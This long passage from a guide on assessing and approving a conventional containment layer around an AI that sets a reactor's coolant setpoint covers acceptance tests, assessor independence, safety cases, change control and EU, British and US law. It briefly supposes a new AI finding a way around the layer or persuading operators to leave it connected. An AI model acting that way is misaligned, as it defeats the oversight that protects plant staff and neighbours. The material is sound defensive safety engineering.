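The 0.01 target allows the layer to let through 0.1 dangerous sequences a year, whether from design faults or broken hardware. Simulated demands on new equipment mostly reveal design faults. For hardware that breaks and waits for repair, engineers normally calculate an average PFD from failure rates and proof-test intervals. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* limits the usual formula to functions with no more than one demand a year, and this layer has ten. The table therefore sets a yearly failure rate for the hardware, with the allowance split equally between design faults and hardware failures.

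The half allotted to design faults is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005, and showing this takes 598 demands without a failure in each class. There are five classes: the four types of unsafe command from the hazard analysis, and demands that arrive while a part is broken. The total is 2,990 demands, which takes six weeks on the bench.

No standard contains these pass marks. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, IEC 61508 assigns a reliability target to a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4. In the table, "invented" marks a value chosen for this example, and a real team would have to justify its own.

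| Criterion | Pass | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Full cooling within 60 seconds in every test | Invented. IEC 61511 requires a stated response time |
| Faults | Safe state after every listed fault | List invented. IEC 61511 requires defined safe states |
| Write routes | None outside the inventory, and the AI's account can change only the coolant setpoint | Invented. Zones and conduits come from IEC 62443 |
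| Design faults | 2,990 independent demands, 598 in each of five classes, no failures | Standard formula. The 95% level is common practice, and the 0.005 is invented |
| Hardware | At most 0.05 dangerous failures a year, by calculation | Invented. Equals 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, in the SIL 1 band |
| Needless takeovers | None in 91 days of shadow mode | Invented limit of one a month, standard formula |
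| Operators | 29 unannounced drills, all complete within 5 minutes of the alarm | Invented |
| After a failed demand | Repair, search for related faults, repeat the first three rows, then 6,030 fresh demands, 1,206 in each class | Invented, following Littlewood and Wright's reasoning |
| New AI version | Shadow-mode commands fall within the five tested classes, or the team tests the new ones | Invented |

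## Who assesses the evidence, and what does their approval cover?

Once the reactor's containment layer has passed every check in its acceptance table, the engineers who built and tested it will want to connect the AI. After months of work they are badly placed to notice what they missed, so someone else has to judge their evidence. A manager has to decide what the AI may do.

### Who is responsible for what?

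| Role | Contributes | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplier | A fixed version of the AI and a list of its known failures | Whether its commands are safe for this reactor |
| Containment supplier | The gateway and monitor, with instructions for their use | Whether 94 °C is the right limit |
| System integrator | The wiring, programs and network on site | Whether the hazard list is complete |
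| Plant operator (the company) | The hazard analysis, plant records and trained staff | Whether its own work is good enough |
| Certification body | A certificate that a product, process or person conforms to a standard | Whether the product suits the site |
| Independent assessor | A judgment on whether the evidence supports the safety claim | Whether to connect the AI |
| Authorising manager | The decision to connect the AI, with conditions | Whether the evidence is sound |

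One company can hold several of these roles. A control-system maker might sell the AI, the gateway and the installation work together. This is convenient, but it gives the supplier of the safeguards a commercial interest in the AI, so the assessor has to come from outside that company.

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) makes the plant's owner responsible for ensuring that assessments take place, although suppliers must also comply with the relevant clauses. The assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Keswick's *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences* (2019) explains that the company that owns the hazard decides whether to start up. It separates findings that should stop the start-up from those that only call for improvement. On the reactor, an unlisted write route would stop the start-up, while a badly worded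 alarm message probably would not.

Keswick also says that some findings will still be open when a system enters service. The manager therefore has to decide whether to accept each open finding, and should record a reason for each one accepted. It would be unwise to give this job to someone whose production target depends on the AI.

### What a component certificate leaves out

According to Keswick, companies in the early years of functional safety put too much emphasis on buying "SIL certified" equipment and expected this to produce a safe system. An equipment certificate covers much less than the safety of the whole system.

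Approval comes with conditions. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the example of a safety controller from the automation company ABB, certified by the certification body TÜV SÜD. The controller's safety manual allows one graphical programming language only up to SIL 2, and a text-based language up to SIL 3 but without loops. If an integrator ignores these restrictions, the certificate does not cover the program, even though the controller itself is certified.

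The certificate also covers only part of the safety function. ABB says its engineering centres' work is limited to the logic solver, the part that decides when to act, "and not the end-to-end safety instrumented system." The voting draft of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) lets engineers apply the standard to one part of a safety function but provides no final safety integrity level (SIL) statement for that part.

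In an invented example, the certified PLC fails dangerously 0.0005 times a year, the thermometers 0.001 times, and the plant's old feed valve, which sticks open once in 15 years, 0.067 times. The total is about 0.068 dangerous failures a year, which exceeds the 0.05 in the acceptance table. A better PLC would barely reduce that total, because the valve accounts for nearly all of it.

Buyers should be especially careful with AI products, because the IEC draft allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs any class of AI software, including a class that the standard's own scope excludes. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL-rated computer even if the AI running on it deserves no safety credit. IEC does not issue certificates, so buyers need to ask which body issued the certificate, what it covers, and under which conditions.

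### How independent must the assessor be?

IEC 61508 distinguishes three degrees of independence for assessors. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work being assessed. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation has separate management and resources. The 2010 edition sets the minimum degree by SIL for hardware and software design, and by the worst consequence for most of the remaining work, including hazard analysis, installation and validation.

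| Minimum independence | Design, by SIL | Other work, by consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Person | SIL 1 | Minor injury |
| Person or department | SIL 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death |
| Department or organisation | SIL 3 | Several deaths |
| Organisation | SIL 4 | Very many deaths |

Where the table offers a choice, complexity, novelty and a lack of experience with similar designs favour the stricter option. A containment layer around an AI is new to nearly everyone. If the team aims for SIL 2, a separate department should assess the design. But a runaway reaction could kill several people, so an outside organisation should assess the hazard analysis and the installation. Hiring that organisation to assess everything would be simpler.

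IEC 61511 has a weaker requirement, which Keswick describes as a senior, competent leader who was not involved in the steps under assessment. An engineer from another of the company's plants could qualify. This much independence may be enough for a familiar trip system, but it seems too little for a company's first AI connected to live control loops.

Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) says the stricter rules at higher SILs are meant to protect against self-confirmation bias as well as technical error. It warns that many organisations discover too late that their assessors belong to the project team. Intertek benefits from this advice because it sells independent assessments, but the standard's own rules support the advice.

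IEC 61508 is about to change. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still listed the third edition's general part as in development, with voting closed on 13 November 2026. The 2025 draft has separate independence tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. The 2010 edition remains current until the third is published, and the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 is also current. An operator planning an assessment for 2027 should agree with the assessor on which edition of IEC 61508 to use.

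An independent assessor may still lack the necessary expertise. The 61508 Association observes that the most serious failures to comply tend to be in areas nobody has addressed, and that people working outside their experience often do not know what they are missing. A process-safety assessor might check every valve without asking whether the AI's account can reach the engineering workstation. The reactor's assessment team needs to understand runaway reactions, industrial networks and AI agents.

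### The assessment before the hazard arrives

A functional safety assessment goes further than validation because the assessor also asks whether the requirements were right. The assessor of the reactor's layer should have noticed the missing low-temperature limit even if every test against the original specification had passed. An audit checks only whether people followed their procedures. The 61508 Association notes that IEC 61511 requires both assessments and audits.

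IEC 61511 suggests five stages for the assessments.

| Stage | When | A question for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the hazard analysis and safety requirements | Does the list include overcooling and the shared pump? |
| 2 | After the design | Do the layer and the SIS have separate sensors? |
| 3 | After installation and validation, before the hazard exists | Can the AI's first live command do harm? |
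| 4 | After some experience of operation | Are there really only ten dangerous sequences a year? |
| 5 | After a modification, and before decommissioning | Which earlier evidence still applies? |

Lundteigen lists Stage 3 as mandatory before start-up and Stage 4 as mandatory at intervals, for example every five years. Stages 1 and 2 are optional, but an operator who skips them may not discover a specification error until after paying for the equipment.

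At Stage 3 the assessor must confirm, among other things, that the installed system matches its specification, that the team has completed validation and resolved earlier findings, and that staff have procedures and training. All this must happen before the project introduces the hazard, which in a new plant usually means before dangerous materials enter the vessels. The reactor already contains them, so the deadline is when the AI's commands can first reach the valve. Shadow mode over a physical one-way link comes before that deadline. Operator-approved commands come after it, because the write path is then open and a fault could send a command without the operator's approval.

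Stage 3 therefore has to come between shadow mode and operator approval, when the assessor has no results from live control yet. A sensible solution is to assess the layer only for the restricted trial, then again before each expansion of the AI's authority.

Lundteigen describes a typical assessment as a few days of preparation for one or two people, then one or two days of visits and interviews, with spot checks of the main documents. Keswick counts more than 590 sub-clauses and list items in IEC 61511 and estimates that writing a first checklist takes several person-weeks. Two days on site seems far too short for a new kind of system. The assessor should at least choose some of the fault tests and watch them.

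### What the AI standards add

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, comes closest to covering the containment layer. It deals with AI inside safety functions, AI used to design them, and safety functions without AI that protect against AI-controlled equipment. Its architecture chapter includes detection mechanisms for switching and a "supervision function" with constraints that keep a system within safe limits. These correspond roughly to the reactor's monitor and safety filter.

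TR 5469 is useful support for the design, but it is a technical report, which provides information and sets no requirements. A supplier's claim to comply with it therefore means very little.

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions. She argues that training data specify an AI's behaviour only implicitly, and that engineers cannot review the result as they would ordinary code. The restriction applies to the containment layer, not to the AI that sends it setpoints, so it is a good reason to build the layer from conventional technology.

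If the layer contains a learned part, such as a fast approximation of a safety filter, that part has to stay unchanged. The introduction to TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards published in identical form as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns that continuously improving a model undermines verification and validation, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

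The planned successor, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, has the same title but a new number, TS 22440, and three parts. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, the requirements, as a project in May 2024. Part 2 is guidance, and BSI's *Artificial intelligence* includes in its scope conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI. Part 3 gives examples to be used with the applicable functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2025). Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and there is no sign yet of a published version.

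This also affects IEC 61508, because its draft third edition requires one class of AI software to meet the extra requirements in TS 22440. If that wording is kept, the new edition could be published before the document it depends on. An operator offered a "TS 22440 compliant" product should ask the supplier which part and which draft it means.

### A short safety case for the reactor

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The IEC draft mentions it as one way to show conformity. Keswick organises his assessments similarly, linking each requirement to an argument and each argument to its evidence. The team then has to say what each test result supports, so a large number of results isn't mistaken for an argument.

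The reactor's top claim could be:

*For the next four months, while the reactor makes product A, the AI can adjust the coolant setpoint and the containment layer will let through dangerous command sequences at a rate of no more than 0.1 a year.*

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The limits leave time to recover | Temperature calculation and worst-case search | The jacket's time constant is below 11.4 minutes, and the reactor heats by at most 2 °C a minute |
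| Every AI command passes through the layer | Inventory of write routes, and attacks by a capable agent on a copy of the network | Nobody adds a connection |
| Design faults let through at most 0.05 sequences a year | 2,990 simulated demands without a failure, and the fault tests | At most ten dangerous sequences a year, similar to those tested |
| Hardware failures let through at most 0.05 a year | Calculation from failure rates | Maintenance staff complete their tests and repairs on time |

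Two challenges could defeat this case. The figures in both are invented.

*Deposits are slowing the jacket's response.* The engineers measured a time constant of 10 minutes, with a possible error of 0.4 minutes, and past records suggest that it grows by 0.2 minutes a month. In the worst case, it reaches 11.4 minutes after five months and the temperature calculation no longer holds, which is why the top claim specifies four months. If a new measurement reaches 11 minutes, the true value could already be at the 11.4-minute limit, given the same error, so the operator should disconnect the AI and clean the jacket.

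*Operators reconnect the AI too readily.* According to the trial log, they did so twice before engineers had finished investigating. If production pressure leads to 30 dangerous sequences a year instead of ten, design faults would let through 0.15 a year and hardware failures another 0.05, for a total of 0.2, twice the claimed rate. A lock that only the safety department can release, with a counter that keeps the AI disconnected after the tenth sequence, would be a better safeguard than reminding staff of the rule.

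Both challenges are to the assumptions that connect the 2,990 clean demands to the plant, not to the demands themselves. Such assumptions are often the weakest part of a tidy safety case.

### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

Critics such as Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, say that a team asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

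In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft had a recent safety case, prepared largely by its manufacturer, BAE Systems, but the case missed the danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the case became a paperwork exercise. It left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

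The reactor's team could easily make the same mistake, because a written argument can feel like a formality after a few uneventful months in shadow mode and a trial without incidents. Keswick found a smaller version of this in process plants, where project teams had closed action items without recording why.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the remedy is to have someone independent challenge the claim and to record the evidence against it. This is right, but an independent adviser's approval is not enough. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose work Haddon-Cave also criticised. For the reactor, the assessor should write down possible objections before reading the team's answers, and should have the raw logs as well as the summaries. The team should keep every failed test, surprising command and rejected objection in a register from which nobody can delete entries.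 If the register is empty after months of testing, the assessor should suspect that nobody searched thoroughly for problems.

Replacing the safety case with a checklist would not remove the bias, because people can also tick boxes without thinking. A written argument at least lets others challenge its assumptions. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them and rename them "risk cases" to remind the people writing them what to look for.

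### What should the approval name?

An approval worded only as "the AI may control the reactor" would still appear to apply after someone had changed the AI, the containment layer and the product. The manager could instead sign something like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI version | Hash of the model weights, with its instructions, tools and permissions |
| Layer configuration | Hashes of the PLC and monitor programs, and all limits, including 94 °C and 70 °C |
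| Operating range | Coolant setpoint only, with the reactor between 78 and 90 °C |
| Plant state | Product A at the normal feed rate, with the pump and all safety sensors working |
| Open restrictions | An engineer on site until staff correct the unclear alarm message |
| Expiry | After four months, after ten dangerous sequences or at any unapproved change, whichever comes first |

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It solves a problem that Keswick met in practice. Factory tests ended without uniquely identifying the program, so nobody could show that the program on site was the one that had passed.

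A language model that runs on its supplier's servers is harder to identify, because the operator cannot hash weights it does not hold and the supplier might change the model without changing its name. A contract can forbid such changes, and the gateway can check the version label, but the operator still has to trust the supplier to label the model accurately. A local copy is better. If that is impossible, the safety case should not depend on which version is running.

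The gateway can also enforce much of the approval by comparing the hashes, the product code and the date with the approved values every minute, and disconnecting the AI when one differs. These conditions then apply even if a busy shift forgets them.

### Which changes reopen it?

The 61508 Association points out that the assessment plan has to state in advance how the team will reassess the system after modifications. The work involved depends on which assumptions the change affects.

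*New model weights* don't change the pipes, valves or temperature calculation, but the operator still has to return the AI to shadow mode and compare its commands with the tested classes, because the mix of commands affects the statistics. If the new model is more capable, the operator also has to repeat the network tests. The same applies to new instructions for a language model, because they can change its behaviour just as much.

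*A new tool or permission* is usually more serious. Suppose the AI may now also raise the feed rate by 25%, and the heat of reaction rises in proportion. In the simplified reactor, the worst heating rate goes from 2 to 3 °C a minute, and full cooling can only lower the temperature by 1 °C a minute once the jacket has responded. If the monitor still triggers at 94 °C and closing the feed brings no immediate benefit, the temperature would peak at about 114 °C, above the 110 °C at which a runaway becomes unstoppable. Preventing a runaway would then depend entirely on the SIS, so the team has to start again from the hazard list. Even if a new tool only reads maintenance records, the team has to review the inventory of routes again, because the tool creates a new connection and the records may contain passwords.

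Replacing a valve with an identical one can be a small change, after which a technician repeats the response-time and flow tests. But suppose the new valve is larger and passes 150 litres a minute instead of 120. Reactor A cools better, but the shared pump delivers only 180 litres a minute, so reactor B gets 30 instead of 60 and heats by 2.5 °C a minute. An engineer who looked only at reactor A would have recorded the change as an improvement.

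*A changed recipe* is easy to miss because it may not alter the AI, the software or the equipment. If the new product releases 10% more heat, the worst-case temperature peaks at 106.7 °C, above the SIS trip at 105 °C. The team would have to lower the trigger from 94 to about 90 °C to keep the original one-degree margin. The team also has to repeat the simulated demands, because they used the old reactor model.

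Nobody has to approve a change in a hurry, because the plant can run on its conventional loop until the AI is approved. If a security patch arrives on a Friday night, the operator can disconnect the AI, install the patch and leave the reassessment until Monday. This works only if staff have kept the conventional loop in good order and still know how to run the plant with it.

### One AI version or any AI?

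If the operator repeated all 2,990 simulated demands for every new version of the AI, the bench tests alone would take six weeks. With a new version every month, the approved one would always be out of date. This makes it attractive to approve the layer once and claim that it is safe with any AI.

Parts of the safety case can support that claim. The temperature calculation covers every sequence of flows that the interface allows, whichever AI chose them. The feed valve's failure rate does not depend on which AI is used either, provided the AI cannot wear the valve out with constant adjustments.

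Other parts of the evidence cannot carry over to a new AI. The simulated demands represent certain kinds of dangerous sequence, and a new AI may produce harder ones. The network tests show only that the agents used in them found no way around the layer. Newer models may find one, as they did on AISI's network. A more persuasive AI might also convince an operator to leave it connected, and no drill with the old version would have tested that.

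If a safety claim has to hold for any AI, the engineers must assume the worst command at every moment, which means tighter limits and more takeovers by the containment layer. An approval for a single well-understood version could allow wider limits, but it would then depend on the AI behaving well.

Two separate approvals would probably work better. One covers the layer and lasts until the plant, the layer or the AI's permissions change, or until an assumption such as the jacket's time constant expires. The other is a shorter permit for each version of the AI. The manager issues it after running the version in shadow mode, comparing its commands with those used in the tests, and trying again to bypass the layer. A routine update might then take two weeks instead of six. If the new version sends commands unlike any in the tests, or finds a way around the layer, the manager has to withdraw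 the layer's approval as well, because the evidence for it was weaker than it seemed.

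## Which laws and regulators require approval?

In the European Union, Great Britain and the United States, the operator of a chemical plant can generally connect an AI to its control loops without a regulator's approval, but must still meet safety duties that cover the whole site. Nuclear plants are the main exception. From 2027, makers of some machine-learning safety components in the EU will also need an outside body's approval.

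| Law | Applies from | Who approves | Independent? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | The AI's supplier | No | The AI, including any AI inside the layer |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The supplier, or an outside body where product law requires one | Sometimes | The AI as part of the product |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | An outside body, for self-evolving safety components | Yes | The component |
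| EU and British major-hazard law | In force | The operator, though an authority examines larger sites' safety reports | Partly | The whole site |
| US process safety rule | In force since 1992 | The employer | No | The process and changes to it |
| US nuclear licensing | In force | The regulator, for changes beyond set limits | Yes | The whole plant |

### When does an AI count as a safety component in the EU?

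The AI Act places its heaviest duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, document the design, keep logs and make human oversight possible. An industrial AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, a use listed in Annex III of the Act (European Union, 2024). It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that must undergo an outside assessment under the EU law on that product.

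The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. An AI now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

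Further conditions apply to critical infrastructure, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of draft European Commission guidelines. The AI must serve digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The organisation using it must also be a designated "critical entity", which means that a member state has identified it as critical under the resilience directive (European Union, 2022).

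The reactor does not meet these conditions because chemical manufacturing is not on the list. An AI that could cause a runaway reaction is therefore outside the category, while an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network can be inside it. Suppliers may not know whether their product falls in the category. McCann FitzGerald notes that an operator does not have to tell them it is a critical entity, and may simply demand high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

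The European Commission's draft guidelines are a weak basis for a firm answer. The Commission published them in May 2026, before legislators had settled the final Omnibus text. Their general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### An optimiser behind a conventional layer

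The reactor's AI is meant to save energy, so its purpose does not make it a safety component, but the consequences of its failure might. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI that improves combustion in household gas appliances. That AI is a safety component if the appliance's design allows a failure of the AI to cause carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire.

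The example suggests that safeguards count. If the containment layer works, a terrible setpoint leads to full cooling and a lost batch, so the operator can argue that the AI's failure endangers nobody. That argument depends on the layer's reliability, and even in the worked example, 0.1 dangerous sequences a year get through. The draft says the danger must be more than theoretical, and it covers an AI that puts a product into an unsafe state or blocks a protective response. It gives no probability at which a risk stops being theoretical, so lawyers could argue either way about this reactor.

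The draft's infrastructure examples do not settle the matter either. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an AI that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand is out of scope because other systems handle the core safety functions. This resembles an optimiser behind a containment layer, but the AI only forecasts. An AI that analyses traffic without triggering changes is also out of scope, while one that adjusts traffic lights is in scope. An AI that writes setpoints is more like the one that adjusts traffic lights.

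Two of the electricity examples are hard to tell apart. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on functions such as load distribution is high-risk, but one that detects them for a human operator to check is not.

A designated water or power company should probably treat an AI with write access as high-risk unless it has strong evidence that the containment layer stops the AI's dangerous commands. The validation results therefore help establish both whether the AI is safe and what its legal status is. If the company later gives the AI more permissions, that status could change along with the safety case.

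The reactor's optimiser seems unlikely to qualify as high-risk through the product route, because it would have to be part of a regulated product, such as the pressure vessel. Under the Commission's draft, selling an AI separately, as an add-on or a remote service, does not exempt it. But an operator who adds general optimisation software to a twenty-year-old plant could reasonably argue that the software is not part of the vessel.

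### A layer that contains machine learning

If the reactor's monitor is a neural network that predicts a runaway and shuts off the feed, it is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm. No one has to show what its failure would do. The draft lists nearly the same system, an AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. An AI that only supervises another safety function also counts.

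A learned monitor at a designated power company would be high-risk from December 2027. One that forms part of pressure equipment would be high-risk from August 2028, if the law on that equipment requires an outside assessment. A monitor that the operator builds for its own reactor might not be part of any regulated product, in which case it would fall into neither category.

Oddly, the learned monitor can therefore be subject to heavier duties than the AI it restrains, while a monitor built from hand-written logic is subject to none under the AI Act because it isn't AI. This gives most operators another reason to use hand-written logic for the containment layer. It could also discourage them from using a learned monitor that would detect danger earlier, though nobody should rely on such a monitor alone.

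### May the supplier assess itself?

For AI used in critical infrastructure, the AI Act lets the supplier check its own documentation and quality system and then sign a declaration of conformity. No notified body (an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products) takes part. The European Union's codes for the kinds of AI that notified bodies may assess include only the biometric systems from Annex III. An independent opinion on an AI for the power grid is therefore voluntary, and an operator who wants one has to pay for it.

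For AI in a regulated product, the law covering that product determines whether an outside assessor, called a notified body, must assess it. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip this assessment if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards officially recognised by the EU. A manufacturer that adds high-risk AI keeps that option, but under the Omnibus it must also follow recognised standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The EU delayed those requirements partly because the standards were late. Until such standards or specifications exist, a manufacturer that adds high-risk AI to pressure equipment cannot use this option.

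An operator that turns a general-purpose language model into a high-risk system may become that system's supplier in law. The original supplier then has to provide documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its AI into a high-risk system. Operators should check for that clause before building on the model, because without the original supplier's help they may be unable to meet their new duties.

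A live trial can need a regulator's approval even where the finished AI does not. Before a supplier tests an unreleased high-risk AI in real-world conditions, it must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the trial counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The Omnibus extended these trials to AI in regulated products such as pressure equipment and lets member states set up their own arrangements for machinery.

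### What the Omnibus changed about the dates

The European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards being ready, so companies should not plan on another delay.

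If a supplier has lawfully sold or installed one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties. This exemption ends only if the design changes significantly. If an AI was first installed at a power company in November 2027, an identical unit could therefore be installed at another site in 2029 and still be exempt.

It is unclear how long that exemption lasts for an AI that changes every month, because the Omnibus does not specify whether new model weights count as a significant design change. An operator should not assume in its compliance plan that they don't. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and a city-run water utility may fall under that rule.

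### Self-evolving safety components in machinery

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. For a short list of products, they must use a notified body, even if they have followed every harmonised standard. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and the same kind of system when it is built into a machine.

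The manufacturer can have the notified body examine a sample of the design, approve its whole quality system, or examine each unit. Examining the unit makes the most sense for a one-off containment layer.

A network that keeps learning after installation clearly counts as self-evolving. A network that engineers trained and then froze is harder to classify, because it no longer evolves but its behaviour still comes from machine learning. A supplier who believes that freezing the network avoids the outside assessment should get that confirmed in writing before selling the product.

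The rule covers only part of the reactor. An optimiser is not on the list because it does not ensure a safety function. A reactor vessel is not normally machinery, although its pumps and stirrer are. A learned monitor sold to stop the feed pump could fall under the rule, but the notified body would then assess it only as a component.

Under the Omnibus, the AI Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the Regulation's first year and a half, notified bodies will work from its existing text, which already roughly describes containment. It requires self-evolving control systems to stay within a defined task, record their safety decisions and remain open to correction at all times.

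### The United States: the employer signs, except at a nuclear plant

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates hazardous chemical processes under a 1992 rule. The rule applies above set quantities of listed chemicals, or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. It therefore doesn't cover a reactor whose ingredients are neither listed nor flammable, even if the reactor could have a runaway reaction.

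Under the rule's management-of-change procedure, the employer has to settle five things before changing a process:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who must authorise it

The only exception is a replacement in kind, a part that meets the original specification. Connecting an AI to the coolant setpoint is plainly a change. A new version of the AI probably is too, since few operators have a specification precise enough to show that two versions are equivalent.

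If the change alters the plant's recorded safety information, such as its operating limits or interlocks, the employer must also carry out a pre-startup safety review. The review confirms that the equipment matches its design, procedures are in place, the change procedure is complete and staff are trained. Under the rule, it must be finished before hazardous chemicals enter the process. For the reactor, the sensible deadline is the same as for the Stage 3 assessment.

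OSHA does not approve any of this in advance. The employer decides who authorises the change, and that person can belong to the project team. The employer must audit its own compliance every three years with at least one person who knows the process, but the rule does not require an outsider. An inspector might not read the paperwork until after an accident.

The operator of a US nuclear plant needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval before making a change, unless the change passes a set of tests in the Commission's rules. The change must not require new technical specifications, which are part of the licence. It must not raise the frequency of an accident more than minimally, or create the possibility of a new type of accident. If the change fails any test, the operator must apply for a licence amendment and wait for the Commission's staff to review the application.

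An AI that adjusted a safety-related loop would have great difficulty passing, because its operator would have to show that it introduces no new kind of failure. An AI that tuned the ventilation in an office building on the same site might pass easily. These tests concern the plant's safety analysis, so they cover the AI, the containment layer and their combined effect. The Commission has been rewriting its regulations under a 2025 executive order, so a licensee should check the text in force before relying on them.

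State AI laws mostly focus on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on companies that train the largest models, but not on a plant operator who connects such a model to a reactor.

California's 2026 law on AI auditors and the Illinois law on AI audits are newer, and their reach is less certain. An operator in either state should check whom the law binds and what the auditor must examine. If the law requires developers to have their own safety practices audited, that audit cannot count towards the reactor's approval, because the auditor will not have examined the reactor's jacket, feed valve or write routes.

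### Great Britain: the operator must convince the regulator

The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) cover sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Operators must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to show the regulator that they have done so. The regulations put the EU's Seveso III directive into British law, and the directive still gives plants in the EU similar duties. Northern Ireland has its own version of the regulations.

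Sites in the lower of two tiers need a written policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier sites must also send the regulator a safety report and review it at least every five years. The regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) acting jointly with an environmental agency, or the Office for Nuclear Regulation at nuclear sites.

HSE examines the report and tells the operator its conclusions, but it does not issue a licence. Its strongest power is to stop a site from operating, and it must do so if the measures to prevent major accidents are seriously deficient. HSE is independent of the operator, but its inspectors sample the evidence and will not repeat 2,990 simulated demands.

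Before making a change that could significantly affect the risk of a major accident, an upper-tier operator must review its safety report and inform the regulator of any revision. Connecting an AI that may send ten dangerous sequences a year to the reactor's protective layers is surely such a change. But the operator decides first whether a change qualifies, and an operator that mistakes the AI for a routine software upgrade might not tell HSE at all.

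None of these duties mentions AI. This is partly a strength, because the law covers the AI, the containment layer, the valves and the staff together, and Parliament does not have to update it for each new kind of model. But the regulations also contain no AI-specific questions for inspectors to ask. Smaller sites outside COMAH still have a general duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable.

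### Should outside certification be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory certification argue that the supplier earns money when the AI goes live and the operator saves energy while it runs, but people living next to the site get neither benefit, cannot inspect the containment layer and never agreed to the risk. The EU already accepts this reasoning for some products. The European Commission's draft describes outside assessment as extra scrutiny for products that could affect public interests such as health, safety and the environment.

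An outsider who sees records from many sites can also detect shared faults that a single operator could not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 reactors have the same containment layer, and a shared fault makes each one let through an average of one dangerous sequence a year instead of 0.1. An operator who sees one such event in the first year cannot conclude much, because a sound layer would let through at least one about 10% of the time. Someone with records from all 1,000 sites would see about 1,000 events instead of the 100 expected from a sound design, and would know that something was wrong.

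A legal requirement also protects careful companies. When assessment is voluntary, an operator who spends months on validation is at a disadvantage against a competitor who connects the AI within a week.

Opponents reply that there are too few people to do the work. If 500 plants each needed six weeks of an expert team's time and there were ten such teams, the last plant would wait nearly six years. Certifiers would either delay useful systems or start approving them after only a brief review. The European Union has already postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, partly because standards and national assessment arrangements were late.

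They also doubt that a certificate can capture the hazard, because a certificate for the AI or the gateway leaves out the reactor's jacket, feed valve and shared pump. Certifying each installation would cover those parts, but only until the recipe next changed. An operator facing another long wait might also put off a repair that needed fresh approval.

The most serious objection to mandatory certification may be false reassurance. People stop asking questions once a system is certified, and managers can point to the certificate after an accident. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft missed the danger despite having an independent adviser. Certifiers also often depend on fees from the companies they assess, so a legal requirement can shift the conflict of interest to the certifier instead of removing it.

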